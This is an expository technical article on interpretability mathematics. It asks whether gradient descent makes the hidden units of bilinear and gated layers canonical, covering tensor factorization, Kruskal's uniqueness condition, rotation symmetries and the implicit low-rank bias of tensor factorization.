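# Implicit bias of gradient descent and the hidden units of bilinear and gated layers

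## What are the hidden units of a bilinear or gated layer, and could they be arbitrary?

The implicit bias of gradient descent is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. Bilinear and gated layers are closely related building blocks of neural networks. Each adds up the results of small computations on its input, called hidden units, and many different sets of hidden units can often produce the same function. The implicit bias therefore matters to someone who wants to explain a network from its weights, because they would like to know whether the units that training produced are the natural parts of the layer or whether another training run would have divided the same function differently.

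### MLP, gated and bilinear layers

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$y = P\,\sigma(Wx)$$

Each entry of $\sigma(Wx)$ is one hidden unit. $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, MLP layers alternate with attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text.

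A gated layer has a third matrix, $V$, and multiplies two projections of the input:

$$y = P\big((Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $Vx$ is the gate. In SwiGLU, the version in many current language models, $\sigma(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$; GEGLU uses a similar smooth curve. Leave $\sigma$ out altogether and what remains is the bilinear layer:

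$$y = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces the gated form to Dauphin and colleagues (2016). They also suggested dropping the nonlinearity and credited the resulting bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

Hidden unit $h$ has a value row $w_h$ (a row of $W$), a gate row $v_h$ (a row of $V$) and an output column $p_h$ (a column of $P$). In a bilinear layer, the unit computes $(w_h\cdot x)(v_h\cdot x)$, multiplies $p_h$ by it and adds the result to the output.

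A bilinear layer with two inputs, one output and a single hidden unit with $w=(1,1)$, $v=(1,-1)$ and $p=1$ computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, which is $x_1^2-x_2^2$. A layer with two hidden units, one that squares $x_1$ and one that squares $x_2$, computes the same function if its output weights are $1$ and $-1$. The two layers have different numbers of units and no unit in common.

With a nonlinear gate, these two layers no longer compute the same function. If we apply SwiGLU's $\sigma$ to the gates, then on the input $(1,-1)$ the one-unit layer gives 0 and the two-unit layer gives about 0.46. So hidden units seem most likely to be arbitrary in the bilinear layer, which also has the easiest algebra.

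### How well bilinear layers perform

Bilinear layers are worth studying partly because they perform nearly as well as SwiGLU. Shazeer trained transformers with matched parameter counts and computation, using 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072 in layers with a third matrix. Log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear and 1.636 for SwiGLU. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 30 million parameters. The loss was 1.337 for bilinear and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes over the data, and 1.337 and 1.336 after equal training time. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while gradually making its gates linear, and its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control run.

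A comparison at roughly 500 million parameters measured how much web text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU layers with bilinear ones made almost no difference, and also replacing standard attention with a polynomial version required about 4% more batches of data. This evidence is quite limited, because the comparison covered only four models, one for each combination of layer and attention, with no broad search over training settings. Polynomial variants did much worse in earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, possibly because the code was already tuned for standard attention at that size. Replacing only the MLP layer seems to require little extra data, at least in models this small.

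### The layer as a tensor

The lack of a nonlinearity makes it possible to multiply everything out. Output number $k$ of a bilinear layer is

$$y_k=\sum_h P_{kh}\Big(\sum_i W_{hi}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j V_{hj}x_j\Big)$$

Expand the brackets and collect whatever multiplies $x_ix_j$:

$$y_k=\sum_{i,j}T_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad T_{kij}=\sum_h P_{kh}W_{hi}V_{hj}$$

The three-way array $T$ is the interaction tensor. Its entry $T_{kij}$ is the weight of the product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in output $k$. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, derived this form for the product $(Wx)\odot(Vx)$, and Pearce and colleagues also multiplied in $P$. Appending a constant 1 to the input absorbs any bias terms.

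The formula for $T$ has a useful shape. Write $p\otimes w\otimes v$ for the array whose entry $(k,i,j)$ is $p_kw_iv_j$. Then

$$T=\sum_h p_h\otimes w_h\otimes v_h$$

Each such term is a rank-one component, and an expression of a tensor as a sum of rank-one components is called a CP (canonical polyadic) factorization. A bilinear layer's weights are therefore a CP factorization of its interaction tensor, with one component per hidden unit, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* The size of a component is the product of the lengths of $p$, $w$ and $v$. To ask whether the hidden units are arbitrary is to ask which factorization of $T$ training produces, and whether it could just as well have produced another.

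The factorized form is also much smaller than the tensor. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, $T$ has about 134 million entries and the three matrices together have about 3.1 million.

There is a complication. Since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same number, only the sum $T_{kij}+T_{kji}$ affects the output. In the two-input example, the interaction tensors (here just $2\times2$ matrices, because there is one output) are

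$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

They differ, but averaging either one with its transpose gives the right-hand matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the general version of this fact, which is that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal. The weights therefore can't be recovered from the function alone. Summing over hidden units loses the factorization, and the symmetry of $x_ix_j$ then loses the antisymmetric part of the tensor.

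### Rank, and the changes that do not count

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices $ab^\top$ that add up to it. Tensor rank is defined the same way, with components $p\otimes w\otimes v$ in place of $ab^\top$. The number of hidden units is only an upper bound on the rank of $T$. For example, the tensor of a layer with 2,048 units may be a sum of just 50 components. Some papers call any sum of $r$ components a "rank-$r$" decomposition, even if fewer would do. Symmetrizing a tensor can also change its rank. The one-unit layer above has an interaction tensor of rank one, but the symmetrized version has rank two.

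Rank matters for arbitrariness because the shortest factorizations of matrices and three-way tensors differ in how unique they are. A product $AB^\top$ stays the same if one multiplies $A$ by any invertible matrix $G$ and compensates in $B$, so a matrix has infinitely many shortest factorizations. If its rank is one, they differ only by rescaling. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the factorization of a three-way tensor is unique under mild conditions, apart from reordering and rescaling.

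The matrix kind of freedom comes back when there is only one output. Suppose the layer has to compute $x_1^2+x_2^2$ with two units. One unit can square $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, but for any angle $\theta$, one can instead square $x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta$ and the other $-x_1\sin\theta+x_2\cos\theta$. This gives a continuous family of two-unit solutions, and the function doesn't determine which one the layer uses.

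Some differences between sets of units are trivial, and it would be silly to count them. The unit symmetries of a bilinear layer are these:

- reordering the units;
- rescaling $p$, $w$ and $v$ against each other within a unit, so that the three factors multiply to 1 (flipping two signs is a special case);
- swapping $w$ and $v$ within a unit.

Ordinary layers have similar symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formulas for reordering units and, with an activation such as ReLU, for multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A SwiGLU layer keeps the reordering and the rescaling of $p$ against $w$, but loses the rescaling of $v$ and the swap of $v$ and $w$ because its $\sigma$ is neither linear nor homogeneous.

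Canonical units are the hidden units that every successful training run reaches, up to these unit symmetries. The rotated squares in the example are not related by unit symmetries, so a training procedure that reached a different $\theta$ on each run would have no canonical units there.

### Is the basis free to choose?

A privileged basis is a set of directions in activation space that the architecture or the training singles out. In an ordinary MLP layer, the architecture singles out the hidden coordinates because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, so rotating the hidden vector before $\sigma$ would change the function. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, count this among the main obstacles to analysing such layers, because it prevents switching to more meaningful directions.

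Bilinear layers seem to allow more freedom in choosing feature directions. Sharkey called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" because linear maps imply no privileged basis, and proposed candidates such as singular vectors or statistically independent directions of the activations. Pearce and colleagues went further and used a method that doesn't depend on which hidden units the layer has. They pick an output direction $u$ (say, the one for the digit 3 in a classifier), use it to collapse the interaction tensor into a symmetric matrix, and take that matrix's eigenvectors as the parts of the computation. For the function $x_1^2-x_2^2$, this method returns the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ even if the layer has the single unit $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, whose rows point along neither.

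The eigenvectors reproduce the layer's computation exactly, so they are a sound way to study the function, but this doesn't mean the hidden units can be chosen freely. $W$ and $V$ taken separately are linear maps with no preferred hidden coordinates. The layer, however, multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and for a change of hidden basis $G$, $(GWx)\odot(GVx)$ is in general not $G\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, whose similarity measure deliberately ignores whether one neuron or many carry out a mechanism, acknowledge in an appendix that the elementwise product fixes the hidden basis for anyone who analyses a single layer's own weights. The architecture therefore determines the coordinates in which the product happens, but not which rows of $W$ and $V$ end up in those coordinates.

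Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most theorems are about gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Both update $P$, $W$ and $V$ rather than $T$ directly, and this can change where training ends.

For example, suppose we fit two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $a+b=2$, with squared error as the loss. Gradient flow from $(0,0)$ raises both at the same rate and stops at $(1,1)$, although $(2,0)$ has the same loss. This tendency to reach one solution rather than another is an implicit bias. If we instead write $a=s^2$ and $b=t^2$ and train $s$ and $t$, each grows in proportion to its own size, so their ratio stays constant. Starting from $s=0.03$, $t=0.01$, training ends at $a=1.8$, $b=0.2$. Training $a$ and $b$ directly from the same starting values would end almost exactly at $(1,1)$.

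Factorized training is strongly biased in the toy problem, but if $s$ and $t$ are exchanged at the start, the solution is exchanged too. An implicit bias towards some kind of solution need not select one particular solution, and the units would be canonical only if it did.

The optimizer can also favor particular axes that the function does not determine. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that adjust a trained network through a small number of new parameters, and shows that two parametrizations of the same weights can train differently. One of its cases is LoRA, which learns a change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. This product has the full $G$ freedom described above. Plain gradient descent treats all rotations of the inner axes alike, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, treats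 only reorderings and sign flips alike.

Supporters of the tensor view have considered training. Sharkey suggested that learning in bilinear layers might be analyzed exactly, as it already has been in deep linear networks. Pearce and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that many weight settings perform equally well, and thought regularization might help find the more interpretable ones.

### Same function, same units, readable units

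Three claims are easily confused: that training runs learn the same function, that they learn the same hidden units, and that those units are interpretable. The third is independent of the other two, because every run could learn the same uninterpretable units, or each could learn different units that are all interpretable. Only the first two claims are at issue here.

Two layers can compute the same function with different hidden units, as the two layers for $x_1^2-x_2^2$ show. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for trained networks. It compares small transformers from four new random seeds with a reference model, all with the same frozen input and output layers. Three of the four matched the reference's output distribution to within the chosen threshold, and the fourth missed that threshold by a factor of about two. None matched the reference's weights, even after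 a search over 32 alignments per pair and a further rotation step, and the mismatch was concentrated in the MLP matrices of one block. The failed search does not prove that no alignment exists, and these were not bilinear layers, but the result is a reason not to infer that networks have the same parts because their outputs match.

The same caution applies to the finding by Pearce and colleagues that the top eigenvectors of bilinear image classifiers look very similar across training runs. Those eigenvectors are computed from the interaction tensor, after summing over hidden units, so they would agree even between two runs whose units had nothing in common.

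## Would a low-rank solution fix the hidden units?

One argument that bilinear layers have canonical units is that gradient descent tends to find solutions with few components, and a tensor usually has only one decomposition into so few. Training should therefore reach the same components every time, and in a bilinear layer the components are the hidden units.

Even if gradient descent tends towards solutions with few components, the hidden units need not be unique. A layer with one output has the same freedom as a matrix factorization, so different sets of units can compute the same function. With several outputs, the function does not determine the interaction tensor, so making the units unique takes stronger conditions than making the components of a known tensor unique.

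### Rotation freedom in matrix factorizations

The simplest case is a layer of squared units with one output, where $w_h=v_h$ and every output weight is 1. Write $u_h$ for the row that unit $h$ uses twice, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $U$. Then

$$y=\sum_h (u_h\cdot x)^2=x^\top UU^\top x$$

The function depends on $U$ only through $UU^\top$. If $R$ is a rotation, so that $RR^\top=I$, then $(UR)(UR)^\top=UU^\top$. Each column of $UR$ is a mixture of the columns of $U$, so replacing $U$ with $UR$ changes the hidden units but not the function. The rotated squares that compute $x_1^2+x_2^2$ are an example.

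Low rank alone does not fix the hidden units. If $UU^\top$ has rank $r$, all the units lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, but they can still rotate within it unless $r=1$. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that removing this freedom at higher rank requires a strong extra condition, such as orthogonal components.

One might hope that gradient flow would settle on a particular rotation, but it just keeps the one it started with. The loss depends on $U$ only through $UU^\top$, so gradient flow has the form

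$$\frac{dU}{dt}=-M\,U$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the data and on $UU^\top$. Multiply both sides by $R$ on the right, and $UR$ obeys the same equation with the same $M$. A run that starts from $U_0R$ therefore computes the same function at every moment as a run that starts from $U_0$, with its units rotated by $R$ throughout. If the entries of $U_0$ are independent Gaussians of equal variance, then $U_0R$ is exactly as likely a start as $U_0$. Every rotation of the final units is equally likely, and two random seeds that learn the same function will almost surely learn different units (unless the rank is one).

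This happens even where training provably favors low rank. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) studied this kind of layer in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*. Their layer has $d$ Gaussian inputs and $d$ quadratic units, and is trained to imitate a layer with only $r$ units. If the initial weights are small enough, training reaches an error proportional to their scale. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $d$ times a power of $r$, which can be far smaller than the number of weights, $d^2$.

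Their proof for the network covers a modified gradient descent, which rescales $U$ at each step and ignores examples with very large predictions. They proved the result for plain gradient descent only in the related problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. The small start also mattered in their simulations of the matrix problem. When gradient descent started at scale 1, it eventually fitted the measurements to within $10^{-4}$, but its error on the target matrix stayed around 0.1.

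The theorems start from $U_0=\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ is a small number and $B$ is any orthonormal matrix. Since $\alpha B$ is $\alpha I$ rotated by $B$, the choice of $B$ affects the units but not the function they compute together. Take the target $x_1^2+x_2^2$ with two inputs and unlimited data. Gradient descent from $\alpha I$ ends at the units $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, while starting with a $B$ that rotates by 45 degrees leads to $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The rescaling and the cut-off in the modified algorithm don't change this, since both depend only on quantities that rotation preserves.

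A low-rank solution can still have many active units. With 100 inputs, 100 units and a target of rank five, a random $B$ typically leaves all 100 units active, with their directions all in the same five-dimensional subspace.

The symmetry of the dynamics depends on equal, fixed output weights. If training also adjusts the $p_h$, a rotation would mix units with different output weights, so gradient flow is no longer symmetric under all rotations. The function still provides no more information about the hidden units. Even without counting rescaling, two bilinear units with one output and four independent rows belong to a four-dimensional family of pairs that all compute the same function. If training favors some members of that family, the dynamics must be the cause, because minimal width doesn't distinguish between them.

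### Kruskal's condition

Several outputs make the problem more rigid, because one set of units has to serve all of them. Suppose a layer has $r$ inputs, $r$ units and two outputs, and suppose for now that we know its interaction tensor. The tensor consists of two matrices, one for each output:

$$M_1=W^\top D_1V,\qquad M_2=W^\top D_2V$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal and hold the output weights. Taken alone, $M_1$ has all the freedom of a matrix factorization. But if the matrices are invertible, then

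$$M_1M_2^{-1}=W^\top D_1D_2^{-1}(W^\top)^{-1}$$

so the value rows $w_h$ are the eigenvectors of a matrix we can compute. Its eigenvalues are the ratios between each unit's two output weights. If these ratios all differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and the rest of the decomposition follows.

Joseph Kruskal proved a much more general result in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number $k$ such that every choice of $k$ of them is linearly independent. Ordinary rank asks only for some such choice, so two parallel vectors reduce the Kruskal rank to one, however many independent vectors accompany them. Let $k_P$, $k_W$ and $k_V$ be the Kruskal ranks of the output columns, value rows and gate rows of $r$ components. Kruskal's theorem, in the form that *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives it,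 is that if

$$k_P+k_W+k_V\ge 2r+2$$

then the tensor has rank exactly $r$ and its decomposition into $r$ components is unique, apart from reordering and rescaling.

With one output, $k_P$ is 1 and the other two terms are at most $r$, so the sum never reaches $2r+2$. If the vectors in each of the three places are linearly independent, the sum is $3r$ and the condition holds for any $r$ of at least two. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) uses the theorem only in this form. The condition can also hold with more components than dimensions. For vectors in general position in $d$ dimensions, *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* gives the limit as $r\le 1.5d-1$, which is 767 components for $d=512$.

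*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but in general not necessary, so a decomposition that fails it may still be unique. The condition is necessary, however, when there are only two or three components, according to *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013).

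### Two layers with one function

Kruskal's theorem starts from the interaction tensor, but the function fixes only the symmetrized tensor. There, unit $h$ combines its output column with a symmetric matrix that Pearce and colleagues also use:

$$S_h=\tfrac12\big(w_hv_h^\top+v_hw_h^\top\big)$$

This matrix usually has rank two, but it still determines $w_h$ and $v_h$ up to scale and a swap, because a product of two linear functions factors in only one way. When several units combine, their sum may no longer determine the weights of each unit.

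Consider a layer that has to compute

$$y_1=x_1^2+x_2^2,\qquad y_2=x_1^2-x_2^2$$

The units $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ will do. So will these:

$$u_1=(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2),\qquad u_2=(x_1-2x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$$

The second output is $u_1$ itself. For the first, $u_2=x_1^2-4x_2^2$, so $(5u_1-2u_2)/3=x_1^2+x_2^2$. In full, the two layers are:

| Layer | Unit | $w$ | $v$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | $x_1^2$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
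| Squares | $x_2^2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| Products | $u_1$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(5/3,1)$ |
| Products | $u_2$ | $(1,-2)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(-2/3,0)$ |

Both layers use as few hidden units as possible, because a single unit would make the two outputs proportional, and they aren't. No unit symmetry turns one layer into the other, since reordering, rescaling and swapping rows never turn a square into a product of two different factors.

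Both layers also satisfy Kruskal's condition. In each, the two vectors in every column of the table are independent, so all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and their sum is 6, exactly the required $2r+2$. Each interaction tensor therefore has a unique decomposition, but the two tensors are different and become equal only after symmetrization. So even if the weights of one trained layer satisfy Kruskal's condition, this does not guarantee that every other two-unit layer with the same function has the same units.

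There are infinitely many other solutions. For any positive $a$, the function $x_1^2-a^2x_2^2$ factors into $(x_1-ax_2)(x_1+ax_2)$, and any two different values of $a$ give a working pair of units. All of these solutions use two units, so the number of units does not distinguish between them, although weight decay might, because they need weights of different sizes.

### When the function does fix the units

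There is a simple test for whether a layer's units are unique when its output columns are linearly independent, which requires at least as many outputs as units. Each output is a weighted sum of the units, and independence means that each unit is also a weighted sum of the outputs. If no narrower layer computes the same function, the units of any other layer with the same width and function must also be weighted sums of those outputs, and hence of the original units. So the units are unique exactly when no weighted sum of two or more of them, with nonzero weights, is a product of two linear functions. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) proves a general criterion of this kind, due to De Lathauwer, for sums of terms that each combine a vector with a low-rank matrix.

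Extra inputs make it harder for a mixture to pass as a unit. Take two units with independent output columns:

- With two inputs, infinitely many mixtures can be units, as in the example above.
- With three inputs, there is typically just one extra candidate. The units $x_1^2-x_3^2$ and $x_2^2-x_3^2$ have the difference $x_1^2-x_2^2$, which also factors, and any two of the three will serve. That leaves three possible pairs.
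- With four inputs and four independent rows, a mixture of both units has rank four, and a single unit has rank at most two. The pair is unique.

The last case extends to many units. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) restates a theorem that applies directly to the matrices $S_h$. The units are unique if all the value and gate rows together are linearly independent and no two output columns are parallel. The output columns need not be independent, so there can be more units than outputs, and two outputs may be enough. The proof takes two mixtures of the outputs and finds the units by solving an eigenvalue problem much like the one for $M_1$ and $M_2$.

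With 512 inputs, the theorem covers up to 256 units. A bias towards few components would help bring larger layers within this limit. If a layer with 2,048 units in effect used only 50 of them, it would have 100 relevant rows in a 512-dimensional space, and rows in general position would be linearly independent.

Real layers usually have more hidden units than outputs, and the known guarantees don't cover them if most of those units are active. Domanov and De Lathauwer also restate a version of Kruskal's condition that replaces $k_W$ and $k_V$ with the largest number $n$ such that the rows of any $n$ units are independent together. This version fixes the output columns, and also fixes the units if those columns are independent. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs, and rows and columns in general position, it works for up to 510 units. With 2,048 active units the output columns can't be independent,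 so another layer's units need not be mixtures of the original ones and the simple test no longer applies.

Uniqueness is still plausible at that width because, after rescaling, 2,048 units have about 3.1 million free numbers, and the function has about 67 million coefficients to match. But having fewer free numbers than coefficients doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Two units with 512 inputs and one output have 2,046 free numbers against 131,328 coefficients, yet they still have the four-dimensional family of alternatives. *Nondefective secant varieties of varieties of completely decomposable forms* (2013) identifies degree two as the exceptional case for such counts when the terms are products of linear functions.

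"General position" is also an assumption about what training produces. A random draw of weights satisfies it with probability one, but trained weights are not a random draw, and some fairly natural arrangements violate it. If two units share a gate row $v$, then any mixture of them is again a single unit with that gate:

$$\alpha(w_1\cdot x)(v\cdot x)+\beta(w_2\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\big((\alpha w_1+\beta w_2)\cdot x\big)(v\cdot x)$$

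This restores the full freedom of a matrix factorization within the group. Two squared units cause a similar problem for any number of inputs, because the difference of two squares always factors. Approximate violations matter too, because when two gate rows are merely close, some mixtures are almost units, and a layer built from them would have almost the same loss.

### Results for polynomial networks

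Much of the recent work on when a function determines a network's weights concerns polynomial networks, in which each unit raises one linear function of its input to a power. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, treat the squared unit as one case. For a single hidden layer of squared units, their sufficient condition amounts to Kruskal's with $w=v$:

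$$k_P+2k_W\ge 2r+2$$

With one output, their condition requires a power of at least three. Squares fail it, as the rotations would lead one to expect.

Their results don't carry over directly to bilinear layers. One of their examples has three inputs, two squared units and two outputs, and its representation is unique whenever the output matrix is invertible and the two rows are independent. The squares layer in the table meets the same requirements, so it is unique among layers of squared units. This is because the only mixtures of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ that are squares are multiples of one or the other. In a bilinear layer, each unit has a separate gate row, so it can also multiply two different factors. This makes the layer more flexible, but its units are harder to identify because these products create the infinite family.

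Depth adds a further ambiguity, because different hidden layers can give the same network output even when each layer's units are unique given what that layer computes. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of squared units that outputs $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. Its first hidden layer can consist of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, or of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, provided that the later weights change to match. This example uses a special choice of weights. They prove that, for almost all weights, a deep network has only finitely many representations as long as each hidden layer passes a somewhat stricter version of the single-layer test. They conjecture that there is only one.

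*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, no biases and a generic polynomial activation that is zero at zero. If the degree is at least $7m^2$, the function determines the weights up to the order of the units, unless some unit is inactive or two units have the same incoming weights. This bound is large (700 for ten units), so the result doesn't cover degree two. But it suggests that the freedom to mix units is specific to low degrees rather than a general feature of neural networks.

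### Spare width

All these guarantees compare layers with the minimum number of units. Usevich and colleagues prove that adding one unit to any hidden layer of a polynomial network gives the same function infinitely many representations. Some of these are harmless. For example, the extra unit might have a zero output column, so its rows have no effect, or it might copy an existing unit's rows and split that unit's output column with it.

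In a bilinear layer, spare width also permits genuinely different units. For any vector $a$,

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=(w\cdot x)\big((v+a)\cdot x\big)-(w\cdot x)(a\cdot x)$$

One unit has become two active units, and neither is a multiple of the original unless $a$ is parallel to $v$. Repeating the step can spread a function that needs 50 units across all 2,048. The interaction tensor doesn't change, so its rank stays the same.

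A bias towards low-rank interaction tensors would therefore not be enough to determine the units of a wide layer. Such a bias constrains only the tensor the units add up to, so training would also have to shrink the spare units to zero or turn them into copies of the necessary ones.

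## Why does gradient descent on a tensor factorization favour few components?

Gradient descent on a tensor factorization tends to leave spare components near zero because small components grow more slowly than large ones. If all of them start very small, one that gets slightly ahead can fit its part of the target before the others have grown noticeably. This removes the error that was making the others grow, so they stay small. The effect is much stronger for three-way tensors than for matrices, but the random start also has more influence on which component grows first.

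### From nuclear norm to rank

The first results were about matrices. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, fitted a product $UU^\top$ to linear measurements of an unknown matrix, with $U$ wide enough to express any positive semidefinite matrix and too few measurements to determine the answer. They conjectured that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), and proved a version of this for measurement matrices that commute. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture by completing $100\times100$ matrices of rank five and ten. With many observed entries, gradient descent approached the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer, it found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower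 effective rank (a continuous version of rank). Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then showed that no norm can describe the bias when completing a $2\times2$ matrix with ones off the diagonal, a zero in one diagonal entry and the other diagonal entry missing. Every matrix that fits has rank two, but the larger the missing entry, the closer the matrix is to rank one. With probability at least one half over the random start, that entry, and therefore every norm of the matrix, grows towards infinity as gradient flow reduces the loss.

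Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the bias as a procedure called greedy low-rank learning. The procedure trains a rank-one solution from near zero until it stops improving, adds a small component in the new direction that lowers the loss fastest, trains at rank two, and continues this way until no new direction helps. They proved that, as the starting point approaches zero, gradient flow follows the first phase of this procedure if a single direction lowers the loss fastest, and the later phases under further technical assumptions. In one of their examples, a $4\times4$ completion problem, gradient flow goes to a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, although a rank-two solution has nuclear norm 400.

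In matrix factorization, the outcome is almost independent of the initialization when the initialization is small. When the loss is the squared distance to a known target, gradient flow from an initialization of size $\alpha$ learns an eigenvalue $\mu$ at about time $\log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu)$, so it learns the largest eigenvalues first. More generally, Li, Luo and Lyu proved that nearly all tiny initializations lead to the same first phase, apart from a shift in time. But this applies only to the matrix $UU^\top$, and the columns of $U$ keep the rotation they started with.

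### Balanced units

*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) extended the analysis to CP factorizations with $N\ge3$ vectors per component. A bilinear layer has $N=3$, and the argument for that case is short enough to give in full.

Let $L$ be the loss as a function of the interaction tensor $T$, and write $G=-\nabla L(T)$ for the direction in which changing $T$ lowers the loss fastest. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the output column $p$ of a unit according to

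$$\frac{dp_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}G_{kij}\,w_iv_j$$

Multiply by $2p_k$ and sum over $k$:

$$\frac{d\|p\|^2}{dt}=2\sum_{k,i,j}G_{kij}\,p_kw_iv_j$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $p$, $w$ and $v$, so $\|w\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ change at the same rate as $\|p\|^2$. The differences between the three squared lengths therefore stay constant during training.

If these differences are small at the start, they become negligible once the unit has grown. Suppose $p$ starts with length 0.01 and $w$ with length 0.02. Their squared lengths differ by 0.0003, so when $p$ reaches length 1, $w$ has length 1.00015. A unit that grows from near zero ends up with $p$, $w$ and $v$ of nearly equal length, so training removes the freedom to rescale the three vectors against each other. Since rescaling is a unit symmetry, this balance does not yet explain which units training finds.

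### The growth law

How fast a component grows depends on its size and on how well its direction agrees with $G$. Write $\hat p$, $\hat w$ and $\hat v$ for the three vectors scaled to length 1, and let

$$\gamma=\langle G,\ \hat p\otimes\hat w\otimes\hat v\rangle=\sum_{k,i,j}G_{kij}\,\hat p_k\hat w_i\hat v_j$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, making the component larger lowers the loss, and the component grows. If $\gamma$ is negative, it shrinks. From the equation for $\|p\|^2$ and its counterparts for $w$ and $v$, the size $s=\|p\|\|w\|\|v\|$ obeys

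$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\gamma\big(\|w\|^2\|v\|^2+\|p\|^2\|v\|^2+\|p\|^2\|w\|^2\big)$$

When the three lengths are equal, each squared length is $s^{2/3}$, so each of the three terms is $s^{4/3}$ and the rate is $3\gamma s^{4/3}$. With $N$ vectors per component, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=N\gamma\,s^{2-2/N}$$

Arora and colleagues had already found a formula of this form for the singular values of a product of $N$ matrices.

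Tensors behave differently from matrices because of the exponent. For $N=2$ the exponent is 1, so a component's percentage growth rate is $2\gamma$, whatever its size. For $N=3$ the percentage growth rate is $3\gamma s^{1/3}$, so it is 100 times lower for a component of size one millionth than for a component of size 1 with the same $\gamma$.

The formula is exact only when the lengths are equal. If their squares differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ is not negative, Razin and colleagues prove for $N=3$ that

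$$3\gamma\,\frac{s^2}{s^{2/3}+\varepsilon}\ \le\ \frac{ds}{dt}\ \le\ 3\gamma\,\big(s^{2/3}+\varepsilon\big)^2$$

The two bounds nearly coincide when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $s^{2/3}$. This may not hold at the start, because shrinking all the initial weights shrinks $\varepsilon$ and $s^{2/3}$ by the same factor. But $\varepsilon$ stays constant during training, so the bounds tighten as the component grows. Vectors with many entries also tend to start fairly balanced. If $p$, $w$ and $v$ each have 512 independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, their squared lengths typically differ by about 9%.

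### Why the law applies to a bilinear layer

Razin and colleagues present their results for tensor completion, the task of filling in a tensor from some of its entries, but they note that the conservation law and the growth law hold for any differentiable, locally smooth loss on the tensor. This is because the derivation doesn't depend on where $G$ comes from.

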